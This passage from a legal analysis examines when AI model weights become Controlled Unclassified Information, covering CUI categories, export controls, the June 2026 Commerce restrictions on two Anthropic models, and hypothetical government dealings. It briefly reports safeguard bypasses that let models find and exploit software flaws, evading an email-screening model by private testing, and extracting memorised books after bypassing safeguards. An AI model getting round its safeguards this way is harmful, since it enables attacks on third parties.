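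Companies have little reason to send CISA their model weights, which are their most valuable file, and the program normally deals with other material. The Department of Defense's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* lists asset locations, assessment reports and building blueprints as examples.

If a submission succeeds, the U.S. Code (2024) exempts the information from FOIA and forbids its direct use in civil lawsuits without the company's consent. Agencies also may not use it for unrelated regulation. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

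The rule does not require the company to protect the copy it keeps. Section 29.7 makes "all persons granted access" responsible for safeguarding the information, and a company needs no grant of access to its own files. The company still benefits, because the ban on using the information in civil lawsuits also covers the copy it keeps.

### Vulnerability and infrastructure categories

The National Archives describes the CUI category Information Systems Vulnerability Information very broadly, as information that, if not protected, "could result in adverse effects to information systems". On its own, this description would cover the weights of any model that is good at hacking, because a thief could use the model to attack computers. It would also cover a textbook on hacking, so the description alone cannot determine what belongs in the category.

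The two authorizing laws, 44 U.S.C. 3554 and 3555(f), suggest a narrower meaning. Section 3554 makes agency heads responsible for securing their agencies' information and computer systems. Section 3555 covers yearly evaluations of agencies' own security, and subsection (f) requires agencies and evaluators to protect information whose disclosure could harm information security. The obvious example is a report listing an agency's weaknesses.

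DARPA's FIRE program also suggests that a model skilled at hacking does not belong in this category. FIRE set out to build tools that find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities in computer-controlled machinery. The *Controlled Unclassified Information Guide* applies the category to data on confirmed vulnerabilities, exploits and patches, but gives no CUI category for the program's modeling and simulation tools. An AI model that finds software flaws resembles those tools, and the list of flaws it finds resembles the protected data. The guide governs only one program, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

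Weights fit the category Information Systems Vulnerability Information, which is CUI Basic, more clearly when the model is part of an agency's own computer system. For example, if an agency uses a model to screen incoming email for attacks, someone with a copy of the weights could test thousands of messages in private until one got past the model, then send it to the agency. The agency could reasonably designate its copy under this category. A contractor's copy could also qualify if the contractor ran the screening system for the agency, but the original that the developer keeps to serve other customers would not.

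The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a provisional version of this category with even looser wording. The National Archives extends it to information on "developing or current technology, the release of which could hinder the objectives of DHS". Almost any technology useful to the department could meet that description, including the weights of a model it runs. But the broad description does not remove the need for an authorizing law, and the category has been provisional since 2018. Where it overlaps with an established category, the National Archives requires people to follow the rules for the established one.

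Another category, DoD Critical Infrastructure Security Information, covers the military's own facilities and systems. The National Archives describes it as information that reveals vulnerabilities in the department's critical infrastructure that, if exploited, would likely cause significant disruption or damage. Examples include vulnerability assessments and information on storing explosives. The weights of a model that controlled a base's electricity supply might qualify if studying them would show an attacker how to shut it off, but the weights of a general office assistant would not. The category is CUI Basic, and its authorizing law, 10 U.S.C. 130e, allows the secretary of defense to withhold such information from FOIA requesters.

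The National Archives describes General Critical Infrastructure Information, also Basic, as covering vital "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual". Model weights are a virtual asset, but the description again refers to harm from incapacity or destruction, which copying does not cause. The category's authority is a presidential memorandum on the security and resilience of critical infrastructure, so an agency that wanted to use the category would have to show that the memorandum requires or permits it to control model weights.

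### Why most categories leave the company's copy unprotected

The table assumes that the weights are closed and that the government-connection rule is met.

| Category | Do weights fit the subject? | Whose copy could it cover? | Basic or Specified | What it was written to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Technical Information | Yes, if the model has a military or space application and is subject to access controls | The Defense Department's, and a contractor's if it holds the weights in support of a defense contract | Specified | Leaks of military technology |
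| General Proprietary Business Information | Yes | The agency's, including copies that its contractors hold for it | Either, depending on the law | Disclosure of a company's secrets by the government |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Rarely | The copy submitted to CISA, and copies that CISA shares | Specified | Release or misuse of security information that companies volunteer |
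| Information Systems Vulnerability Information | Mainly for models inside an agency's systems | The agency's, and that of a contractor running the system for it | Basic | Attacks on agencies' computer systems |
| DoD Critical Infrastructure Security Information | Only if the weights reveal a serious weakness in military infrastructure | The Defense Department's, and that of a contractor operating the infrastructure for it | Basic | Attacks on military facilities and operations |

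General Proprietary Business Information, the category that best describes weights, does not require the company to guard them. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights from the company's own servers, nobody would have violated the Trade Secrets Act, because no official would have disclosed anything. The company would not have broken any rule of the category either, however careless it was. The spies might have broken other laws, but those laws apply whether or not an agency holds a copy marked as CUI.

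Protected Critical Infrastructure Information has the same gap. When Congress amended the program's definitions in 2015, it specified that the amendments gave the secretary of homeland security no new power to set cybersecurity standards for private organizations, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The program relied on companies to volunteer information, and they would probably have shared much less if each submission had brought new security duties.

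Controlled Technical Information avoids this gap because its authorizing law is a contract clause that binds the company directly. But the category requires a defense contract and a military application, and many commercial models have neither.

Leaving companies to guard their own secrets is reasonable when they bear most of the loss from a leak. A soft drink maker loses sales if its recipe leaks, so it has a strong incentive to protect the recipe. The theft of a powerful model's weights could also harm people with no connection to the company, such as victims of cyberattacks that the thief carries out with the model. The company may therefore spend less on security than those people would want, and neither the Trade Secrets Act nor the critical infrastructure program requires it to spend more.

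## Do export controls on model weights make them CUI?

Unlike most CUI categories, export controls bind private companies directly, so a company can violate them without ever having had a government contract. The Commerce Department wrote its first export control for model weights in January 2025, and in June 2026 it used export law to restrict two named models, but neither action turned a company's own weights into CUI.

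### What an export control restricts

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority for controlling exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and issues licenses. The State Department controls weapons exports separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

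Two parts of the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* matter most for weights. A company exports an item if it sends or takes it out of the United States "in any manner", so uploading a controlled file to a server in Ireland counts even if the company owns the server. A company also exports "technology" or source code if it releases either to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lawyers call such a release a "deemed export" because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. If a model's weights require a license, a company in San Francisco may need one before an Indian engineer on a work visa can open the file.

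The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of either. According to the June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release because it reveals nothing.

The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run and people cannot easily read. Weights resemble object code in this respect, so a company could argue that showing them to a foreign employee is not an export. But in 2025 BIS listed weights as technology, not software. The Harvard Law Review essay also concludes that giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology.

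### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, was published on January 15, 2025. It added entry 4E091 to the list of export-controlled items. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the entry covered the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models.

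A company would have needed a license to send such weights to any foreign country, including an ally, unless an exception applied. Officials would have judged each application by the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted.

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and the bureau noted that reverse engineering these may be much easier than training new weights. It also allowed American companies to store weights abroad under strict security conditions, because they might need to do so to serve foreign customers well.

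No company ever had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

The rule's present status is less clear. The Harvard Law Review essay treats it as rescinded, but a June 30, 2026 alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, refers to a "non-enforcement policy". An agency normally repeals a regulation by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, and a press release does not have the same effect. Entry 4E091 may therefore still be in the regulations even though BIS does not enforce it. Either way, no company currently needs a license because of the entry.

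Whether entry 4E091 is repealed or just unenforced could still matter to DARPA, which relies on that entry alone when it marks the weights of very large closed models as CUI in its DICE program. A repealed regulation could not serve as an authorizing law, though an unenforced one might.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that the company now needed a license to export its new models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. This was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that a particular kind of transaction requires a license. Just Security, an online law journal, noted that the department had fairly regularly sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China.

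The license requirement applied to foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had warned the government about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Users who did so could have the models find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

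Lutnick relied on two legal provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

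The second provision fits Lutnick's letter poorly because it concerns particular users in particular countries, while the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

Most of the legal argument has been about access to the models rather than their weights. Lutnick treated answering a foreign user's prompts as an export, although the user never receives the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

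The department could reply that access amounts to a release because of distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to an enormous number of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unpersuasive because the regulations exempt object code from the rule on deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously recover source code from it.

None of this would help a company that wanted to send the weights abroad, since that is an export in the ordinary sense. A court could reject the department's view of remote access and still let the department control exports of the weights. The objection about countries, however, applies to exporting the weights as much as to remote access.

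An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls in two stages over the following week. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began returning on July 1, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

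The Commerce Department could act this quickly because it needed nobody else's approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, an agency designating information as CUI can use only categories that the Information Security Oversight Office has approved.

The department could write a more general control. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could set technical thresholds for models of concern and publish them under 0Y521, a holding entry in the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a license.

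### Why export-controlled weights are not automatically CUI

The CUI Registry has a category called Export Controlled, which probably explains why many people assume that all export-controlled information is CUI. In a 2015 version of the Registry, the National Archives described the category as unclassified information about items whose export could harm national security and nonproliferation objectives. The description expressly includes dual-use items, items identified in the export regulations, and license applications. The Registry's change log records no change to this description.

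Weights that BIS had restricted, whether through a list entry or a letter, would fit this description well. But fitting a category is only one of the tests for CUI, and a company's own copy would still fail the government-connection rule. Lutnick's letter changed what Anthropic could do with its weights, but not who had made them or for whom, and it did not give any agency a copy.

Practitioners reach the same conclusion. TrustedSec's *CUI and Export Controls* (November 2026) calls the belief that all export-controlled information is CUI a misconception. North Carolina State University's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, written for its researchers, states that proprietary research without federal funding is not CUI even if export regulations apply to it. Funding is only a rough guide to whether information is CUI. A Defense Department leaflet, DCSA (2022), comes closer to the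 actual test by stating that intellectual property is not CUI unless it was created for a government contract or is included in a contract's requirements.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 736* (2024), the Commerce Department does not publicly disclose information it obtains for license applications unless the secretary approves. If Anthropic had applied for a license in June 2026, the copy of the application in the department's files could have been CUI, but the company's own draft would not have been. The department's files would probably not have contained the weights, because an application would normally describe a model without including them.

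If an agency held a copy of export-controlled weights, it could probably mark that copy as Export Controlled while a valid export control applied to the weights. The Registry's description lists controlled items alongside license applications, and DARPA applies the marking to weights. TrustedSec argues that the marking is for information *about* export controls, which would cover the license application but not the weights, but the Registry's description seems the better guide. TrustedSec is right, though, that the authorizing law must concern how agencies handle information, so an export rule that restricted only private companies would not be enough.

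A related category, Export Controlled Research, would be harder to apply to a finished model. The National Archives says it covers systematic investigation and study, and cites a single provision of the export regulations for it, 15 CFR 734.8(b). The category is CUI Basic.

The FAR Council has proposed excluding contractors' information from CUI, except where a law specifically requires the contractor to protect it. Export controls bind contractors, so an agency could argue that this exception applies to a contractor's export-controlled weights. The contractor could answer that a ban on sending a file abroad is not a duty to protect it. Even if the agency won, weights that the contractor had developed for its own business would remain outside CUI under the separate exclusion for information in a contractor's own systems.

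### CUI is not limited to Americans

Non-Americans can handle CUI. The usual test for sharing it is whether the recipient has a "lawful Government purpose". The Code of Federal Regulations defines this as any activity that the US government authorizes or recognizes as within its legal authority or that of bodies such as state police. The definition does not mention citizenship. Under the same regulation, agencies should make agreements, when feasible, before sharing CUI with foreign entities, which implies that such sharing is allowed.

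An agency that wants to exclude foreigners has to add a separate marking. "NOFORN" bars release to foreign governments, organizations and nationals, "REL TO" limits foreign release to the countries or international organizations it names, and "DISPLAY ONLY" lets named foreign recipients see information without keeping a copy. TrustedSec maintains that an agency needs a specific law to use any of these, which makes them rare. The National Archives is less strict, telling agencies in its published answers that they can apply the markings "as appropriate" to restrict CUI further.

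Suppose an agency held a copy of a company's weights and marked it simply "CUI". The agency could share the copy with a British government laboratory for joint safety testing, unless another law or an agreement with the company prevented it. If the weights were also export-controlled, the agency would have to check the export regulations separately.

### Theft inside the United States

Unlike the CUI program, export controls cover weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers. They restrict where the weights may go and who may receive them, but they impose no general duty to secure weights kept in the United States. The AI Diffusion rule would not have added one, because its security conditions applied only to weights stored outside the country.

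If a foreign spy broke into that server and copied the weights to Beijing, the weights would have left the country without a license, but the spy would have committed the violation. Section 734.15 requires authorization for any act that causes a release, including the use of "access information" such as a password. The company would not have sent the file or shown it to anyone. At most, it would have created potential access, which BIS does not count as a release. If an American stole the weights and kept the copy in Ohio, there would be no export until the thief gave it to a foreigner or took it abroad.

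Licensing encourages some precautions. A company that must keep controlled weights from its foreign employees has to know who can open the file, so it may keep better records and give fewer people access. But these measures restrict access by nationality, and American employees can also take bribes or be tricked by fake login pages.

Officials can also bargain for better security when a company wants a license. In the letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios. Such promises could include protection against theft, but he gave no details in the letter. If a court decided that remote access is not an export, the government would have much less leverage over a company that kept its weights in the United States and served foreign customers remotely.

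## In which dealings with the government would a lab's weights become CUI?

Agencies buy AI models, test them and sometimes fund the development of new ones. Each of these dealings can make a different copy of the weights subject to the CUI rules. This section compares them using a hypothetical American company, Alder, which trains a closed-weight model called Heron with its investors' money and plans to sell it to any paying customer. The example assumes that no export control applies to Heron, because an export control could give an agency a second CUI category for any copy it held.

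### Commercial sale only

Alder keeps Heron on its own servers and sells access to banks, schools and the public. No copy of the weights is CUI, because Alder made them for its own business and no agency has them.

A lab's weights do not become CUI just because a customer uses them for government work. Suppose a defense contractor licenses a copy of the weights and uses it to draft reports for the Army. If the contractor enters CUI into the model, its contract will require it to protect the prompts and the reports. But the Army neither supplied nor ordered the weights, and the contractor bought its copy for its own use, as it did its word processor. The answer could differ if the contractor bought the copy for the Army and was only keeping it on the Army's behalf.

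### An agency buys access over the internet

An agency now subscribes to Heron. Its staff send questions to Alder's servers and receive answers, but never the weights.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published in February 2026, describes a deal of roughly this kind. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The deployment is "cloud-only". OpenAI runs the safety software around the model and does not put its models on "edge devices", computers in the field where the military might use the models in autonomous weapons. If Alder agreed to similar terms and kept control of the weights, the agency would have no copy to designate.

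The answer is less obvious if Alder runs a separate copy of Heron on servers reserved for the agency. Under § 2002.14(h) of the Code of Federal Regulations, a system counts as federal if a company operates it on an agency's behalf, providing information processing that the agency might otherwise do itself. Running a model on an agency's documents seems to fit that description closely. The regulation treats such a system as the agency's, so Alder could no longer easily claim that it keeps the weights in "its own systems". An official could also argue that Alder maintains this copy to process federal information, which is close to the regulation's definition of acting on an agency's behalf.

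Even so, there would usually be no law authorizing the separate copy's designation as CUI. The best candidate, the Trade Secrets Act, covers only secrets that officials learn at work, and no official has learned one here. A copy of Heron that screened the agency's email for attacks might be an exception, since the CUI category for information systems vulnerabilities could cover it.

The agency's questions to the model are a separate matter from the weights. In Notice 2026-01, issued on March 30, 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering CUI into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled" or connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control. Read literally, this rules out even commercial clouds that the government has approved for CUI. However, the same sentence also mentions systems "otherwise connected" to environments without accreditation, so ISOO may have meant only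 unapproved systems. Under either reading, the prohibition covers what staff type into a model and does not require Alder to guard the weights.

### An agency installs the weights on its own system

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. By late August, the laboratory was running o3 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

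A private company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the Department of Energy. Triad holds the weights for the department, which meets the government-connection rule. If Alder made the same arrangement for Heron, the department could designate the laboratory's copy under General Proprietary Business Information, because Heron's weights are a trade secret. Alder's original would stay outside the CUI program. The laboratory's announcement about o3 does not mention CUI, so any CUI marking on that file is not public.

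Copying an unclassified file onto a classified network does not classify it. Section 2002.14(a)(2) expressly lets agencies protect CUI with the safeguards they use for classified information, so an unclassified model can be stored on a classified machine and still be CUI. If the laboratory's staff trained Heron further on classified data, the government would have produced the new version and officials could classify it. The new version could not then be CUI, because CUI excludes classified information.

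Alder might also deliver encrypted weights and keep the key, using hardware that decrypts them only while the model is running. The agency could then use Heron without being able to read the file. The regulation does not define "possesses", so Alder could argue that the agency holds only scrambled data. That argument seems weak, since people would ordinarily say that someone who keeps a locked briefcase in a safe possesses what is inside.

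A CUI marking alone would not keep Heron at one laboratory. Under § 2002.16, agencies "should disseminate and permit access to CUI" when this serves a lawful government purpose and no law or approved restriction prevents it. Researchers from several nuclear weapons laboratories already use Venado. If Alder wanted to stop the Department of Energy from passing Heron to another agency, it would do better to write that restriction into the license than to rely on the marking.

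### A government tester examines the model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main tester of commercial models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda.

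Whether the weights become CUI depends on whether the tester receives them or only a way to use the model, and the public descriptions are unclear on this. NIST reports that developers often "provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Testers on a classified network cannot reach a company's ordinary servers, so somebody must put the weights on that network or on a classified cloud connected to it. The company could do this itself and might keep control of the weights throughout.

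NIST has a second testing program, AITE, which planned to begin evaluations in August 2026. According to Defense One (2026), developers "submit" their models and the program tests them on non-public datasets. Submitting a model could mean sending a file or opening an account for the testers.

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is ambiguous in the same way. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency applies. Developers could give the government "access" to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk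 and intellectual property, but mentions neither weights nor CUI.

The order left safeguards for weights to be worked out later, according to legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know who had access to it. The framework may well specify how agencies must mark and store any weights they receive.

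Suppose first that Alder gives CAISI only an account on its servers. No copy of the weights is then CUI. CAISI's findings might be CUI, for example if they describe a prompt that defeats Heron's safeguards and a Registry category covers that information. A report that CAISI sent to Alder would come from an agency, so Alder could hold CUI about Heron even though Heron's weights were not CUI.

If Alder hands over the weights, CAISI's copy can be CUI under General Proprietary Business Information, just like the laboratory's copy. This is true even though Alder took part voluntarily, because the government's possession of the weights is enough. NIST says evaluators from across the government may take part in tests, and any copies they received would have the same status.

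The versions with reduced safeguards are a harder case. Alder may already have one, since developers usually add many of a model's safeguards late in training. A file that Alder made for its own research does not become the government's because a tester asks to see it. But if CAISI asked Alder to train such a version for the tests, Alder would arguably have created those weights for the government, and the exclusion for private information would no longer clearly cover Alder's own copy. Alder would have a duty to protect that copy only if the testing agreement included CUI terms. The ordinary version of Heron would be unaffected.

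Alder would probably want CAISI to delete the weights after the tests. Under § 2002.14(f), an agency may destroy CUI only when it no longer needs the information and the government's schedules for keeping records allow it. An agency that promised to delete Heron after 30 days would first have to check that those schedules allowed this. The regulation would also require the agency to make the deleted weights "unreadable, indecipherable, and irrecoverable".

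Better testing methods might let CAISI evaluate a model without being handed its weights, so it would have no copy to designate as CUI or to lose. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data without its owner having to hand it over. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two are researching ways to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test itself must stay confidential.

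### An agency pays for a new model

A company's own copy most clearly becomes CUI when the company creates the weights for the military and the military restricts their distribution. Suppose the Army hires Alder to train a new model, Osprey, that plans supply routes in combat. Because Alder creates the weights for the government, its own copy meets the government-connection rule even before the Army receives anything. Osprey has an obvious military application, so if the Army restricts distribution of the weights, they are Controlled Technical Information. The defense contract clause then requires Alder to protect them on its own servers.

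Government funding would not make a lab's weights CUI unless they fell within a CUI category. If the National Weather Service paid Alder for a model that forecasts rain, Alder would be creating the weights for an agency, but the agency would probably struggle to find a law that lets it restrict them. Without such a law, the weights would not be CUI.

**License rights.** People often run together two questions about a model that the government paid for: what the government may do with it, and whether it is CUI. License rights settle the first. Under the standard clauses in defense contracts, a company usually keeps ownership of the data and software it develops, and the government receives a license that depends largely on who paid for the development:

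- If the government paid for all of it, the government gets "unlimited rights" and may use, copy and release the material for any purpose.
- If both paid, the government gets "government purpose rights". It may share the material with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use.
- If the company paid for all of it, the government gets narrow rights to use the material internally, called "limited rights" for technical data and "restricted rights" for software.

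For commercial software, such as Heron, the government generally accepts the license the company offers its other customers. Whether weights count as software or data therefore matters more for licensing than for whether they are Controlled Technical Information, which includes both.

Whether weights are CUI does not depend on any of these licenses, because the definition in § 2002.4(h) does not mention ownership or licenses. Alder could own Osprey and still be unable to offer it to a foreign shipping company, because the weights are Controlled Technical Information. Conversely, the Army could have a broad license to Heron and hold a copy of it without making Alder's original CUI.

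The rights do affect which category an agency can use. If the Army has unlimited rights in Osprey and may give it to Alder's competitors, the weights are hard to describe as Alder's trade secret, so General Proprietary Business Information fits poorly. Controlled Technical Information avoids this problem because it protects military technology rather than the company's business.

License rights also determine who may publish the weights. With unlimited rights, the Army could post Osprey online without asking Alder. But the weights would remain CUI until the Army released them through its official process, and the license would not excuse an Army engineer who posted them on a personal website before then.

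**Government help without a government order.** The start-up Atomic Canyon used a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build its own AI model from scratch for the nuclear industry, according to the laboratory. If Alder trained Heron this way, it would still be making the model for its own customers. But the laboratory, which belongs to the Department of Energy, would have a copy on its machine during training, and that copy could be CUI as proprietary information.

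Alder would then download the finished weights from a government computer. An official who read the rule very literally might say that the weights "came from" an agency and had lost the exclusion for private information. It makes more sense to ask who produced the information than whose computer stored it. A company in this position would be wise to settle the point in its agreement with the laboratory.

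### A company fine-tunes its model on CUI

Suppose the Army gives Alder ten thousand helicopter maintenance reports marked as Controlled Technical Information, and Alder fine-tunes a copy of Heron on them. The original Heron is unchanged and remains outside the program. The fine-tuned version is connected to the government because Alder made it for the Army, and it may be Controlled Technical Information because of what it does. But does training on CUI by itself make a model CUI? The answer matters most for a model that would not otherwise fit a category, such as an office assistant that an agency fine-tunes on its personnel files.

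Precision Federal says in *CUI handling for federal AI systems* that weights fine-tuned on CUI "inherit" its sensitivity and that the model must stay on systems approved for CUI. The company cites no authority for this and sells CUI-handling services, so this is an opinion, though a cautious client might reasonably follow it.

The provision in the Code of Federal Regulations closest to this problem is § 2002.4(pp), which defines re-use as "incorporating, restating, or paraphrasing" information into "a newly created document". A memo that copies a paragraph from a CUI report is therefore CUI too. Weights can count as a document because the term includes "data compilations from which information can be obtained". Section 2002.36(c), which covers files that predate the CUI program, requires agencies to mark a new document "(or other re-use)" that draws on protected information.

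It is harder to say whether training "incorporates" the reports, because training adjusts the weights but does not paste text into them. If Heron has learned only that a certain pump tends to fail in cold weather, it resembles a mechanic who has read the reports and remembers the gist, and people are not marked as CUI for what they remember. But if Heron can recite the reports, anyone who steals the weights can get the reports too, so the weights function as a copy.

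Models can do this with at least some of their training text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but had not memorized most books to that extent. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) reports recovering nearly all of the same novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only a few percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

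These results do not apply directly to maintenance reports. A famous novel appears many times in a training set gathered from the internet, but a report might appear only once, so the model is less likely to memorize it. However, companies often go through a small fine-tuning set several times when training a model, which makes memorization more likely.

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that song lyrics were present in the weights of OpenAI's models, because simple prompts could make the models reproduce them. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures used to train it. Neither decision concerns CUI, but both are consistent with a test based on whether someone can recover the original material from the weights.

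**What agencies have said.** ISOO's Notice 2026-01 does not address whether weights changed by CUI become CUI themselves. It requires agencies to apply the CUI rules to AI systems and advises them to consult technical staff. ISOO evidently understood that information fed to a system can change its weights, because the notice distinguishes "open" AI systems, which may update their "internal parameters based on new information", from "closed" ones, which stay fixed until a developer changes them. (These terms are unrelated to open-weight and closed-weight models.)

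DARPA has treated models trained on certain military data as Controlled Technical Information in two of its programs. Its practice is better evidence than a vendor's advice because DARPA has authority to designate such information.

**Automatic inheritance goes too far.** Suppose a federal employee pastes one CUI memo into the public version of Heron, in breach of ISOO's notice, and Alder's terms allow it to train on customers' conversations. The memo ends up among the trillions of words used to train the next general version. It is still CUI, because an unauthorized disclosure does not remove that status under § 2002.18(j). If weights always inherited the status of their training data, this one memo would make Alder's main commercial product CUI.

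Without an agreement, Alder would have no duty to protect the weights, but any defense contractor that used the new version could have a serious problem. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this result. Treating weights as CUI only if the CUI can be recovered from them would avoid it, because a model is unlikely to have memorized one memo it saw once.

The same test usually favors treating the weights as CUI when a model has been deliberately fine-tuned on protected text. The agency knows that the text was used in training, and a failed attempt to extract it does not prove that nobody else could. The CUI order's presumption against designation in cases of significant doubt might still weigh against designating a model trained only on statistics drawn from the reports, or on text from which the agency had removed the protected details. It carries much less weight for a model that Alder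 trained repeatedly on the reports themselves.

A fine-tuned version designated as CUI would take the category of its training data. For example, weights from which someone could recover tax returns would need the marking and controls for federal taxpayer information. The marking has to cover the whole fine-tuned version because training spreads what the model learns across the entire file. An official could not mark one part and leave the rest uncontrolled, as they can with paragraphs in a paper report.

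Engineers can reduce the problem by leaving the original weights as they are and storing the changes in a much smaller file, often called an adapter. Alder could then protect the adapter as CUI and keep using the original Heron freely, as long as it also protected any copy that combined the two.

### The company publishes the weights

Finally, Alder makes Heron an open-weight model by posting the file online. It may do so even if Los Alamos and CAISI hold copies marked as CUI, because those markings never applied to Alder's original.

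Once Heron's weights are published, the government has no reason to protect its copies, because the weights are no longer a trade secret and open-weight models cannot be Controlled Technical Information. Under Section 2002.18, agencies should lift CUI controls, or "decontrol" the information, as soon as practicable once it no longer needs them. An agency that kept the CUI label on a file anyone could download would be misusing the label.

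Under the regulation, "public release" means an agency's own official release of information that it designated, so Alder's announcement does not count as one. The agencies' copies lose their protection because the authorizing law no longer covers them, and the agencies should lift the controls themselves. Decontrol alone does not authorize an agency to publish anything, so if Alder had posted Heron under a license with conditions, the agencies would still have to follow those conditions.

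However, Alder's own copy of Osprey, the model it trained for the Army, is CUI, and posting it online would not change that. The posting would be an unauthorized disclosure, and other contractors would still have to protect their copies even though anyone could download the same file. The Army could decide to lift the controls, but § 2002.18(k) forbids it to do so to hide the leak or avoid accountability for it.

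If a thief stole Heron from Alder's servers and posted it, the provision that keeps leaked CUI under control would not clearly apply, because the regulation defines an unauthorized disclosure as one by an "authorized holder", which a thief is not. The government's copies would keep their CUI label only as long as the weights still counted as a trade secret, and that would be harder to argue as more people downloaded them.

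A copy of an open-weight model need not be CUI, even if it is made or held for the government. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, according to NIST. A month earlier, NIST was looking for companies to host and run open-weight models for such evaluations, as CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported. A company that did this would hold the weights for an agency, but no law would restrict a file that was already public. If CAISI fine-tuned the model on CUI, the new version could be CUI even though the original remained public.

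| Dealing | Alder's own copy | The government's copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial sale only | Not CUI | None | Alder made Heron for its own customers |
| 2. Access over the internet | Not CUI, except perhaps a separate copy that guards an agency's network | None | The agency receives answers, not weights |
| 3. Installation on an agency's system | Not CUI | CUI: General Proprietary Business Information | The agency possesses a trade secret that officials may not disclose |
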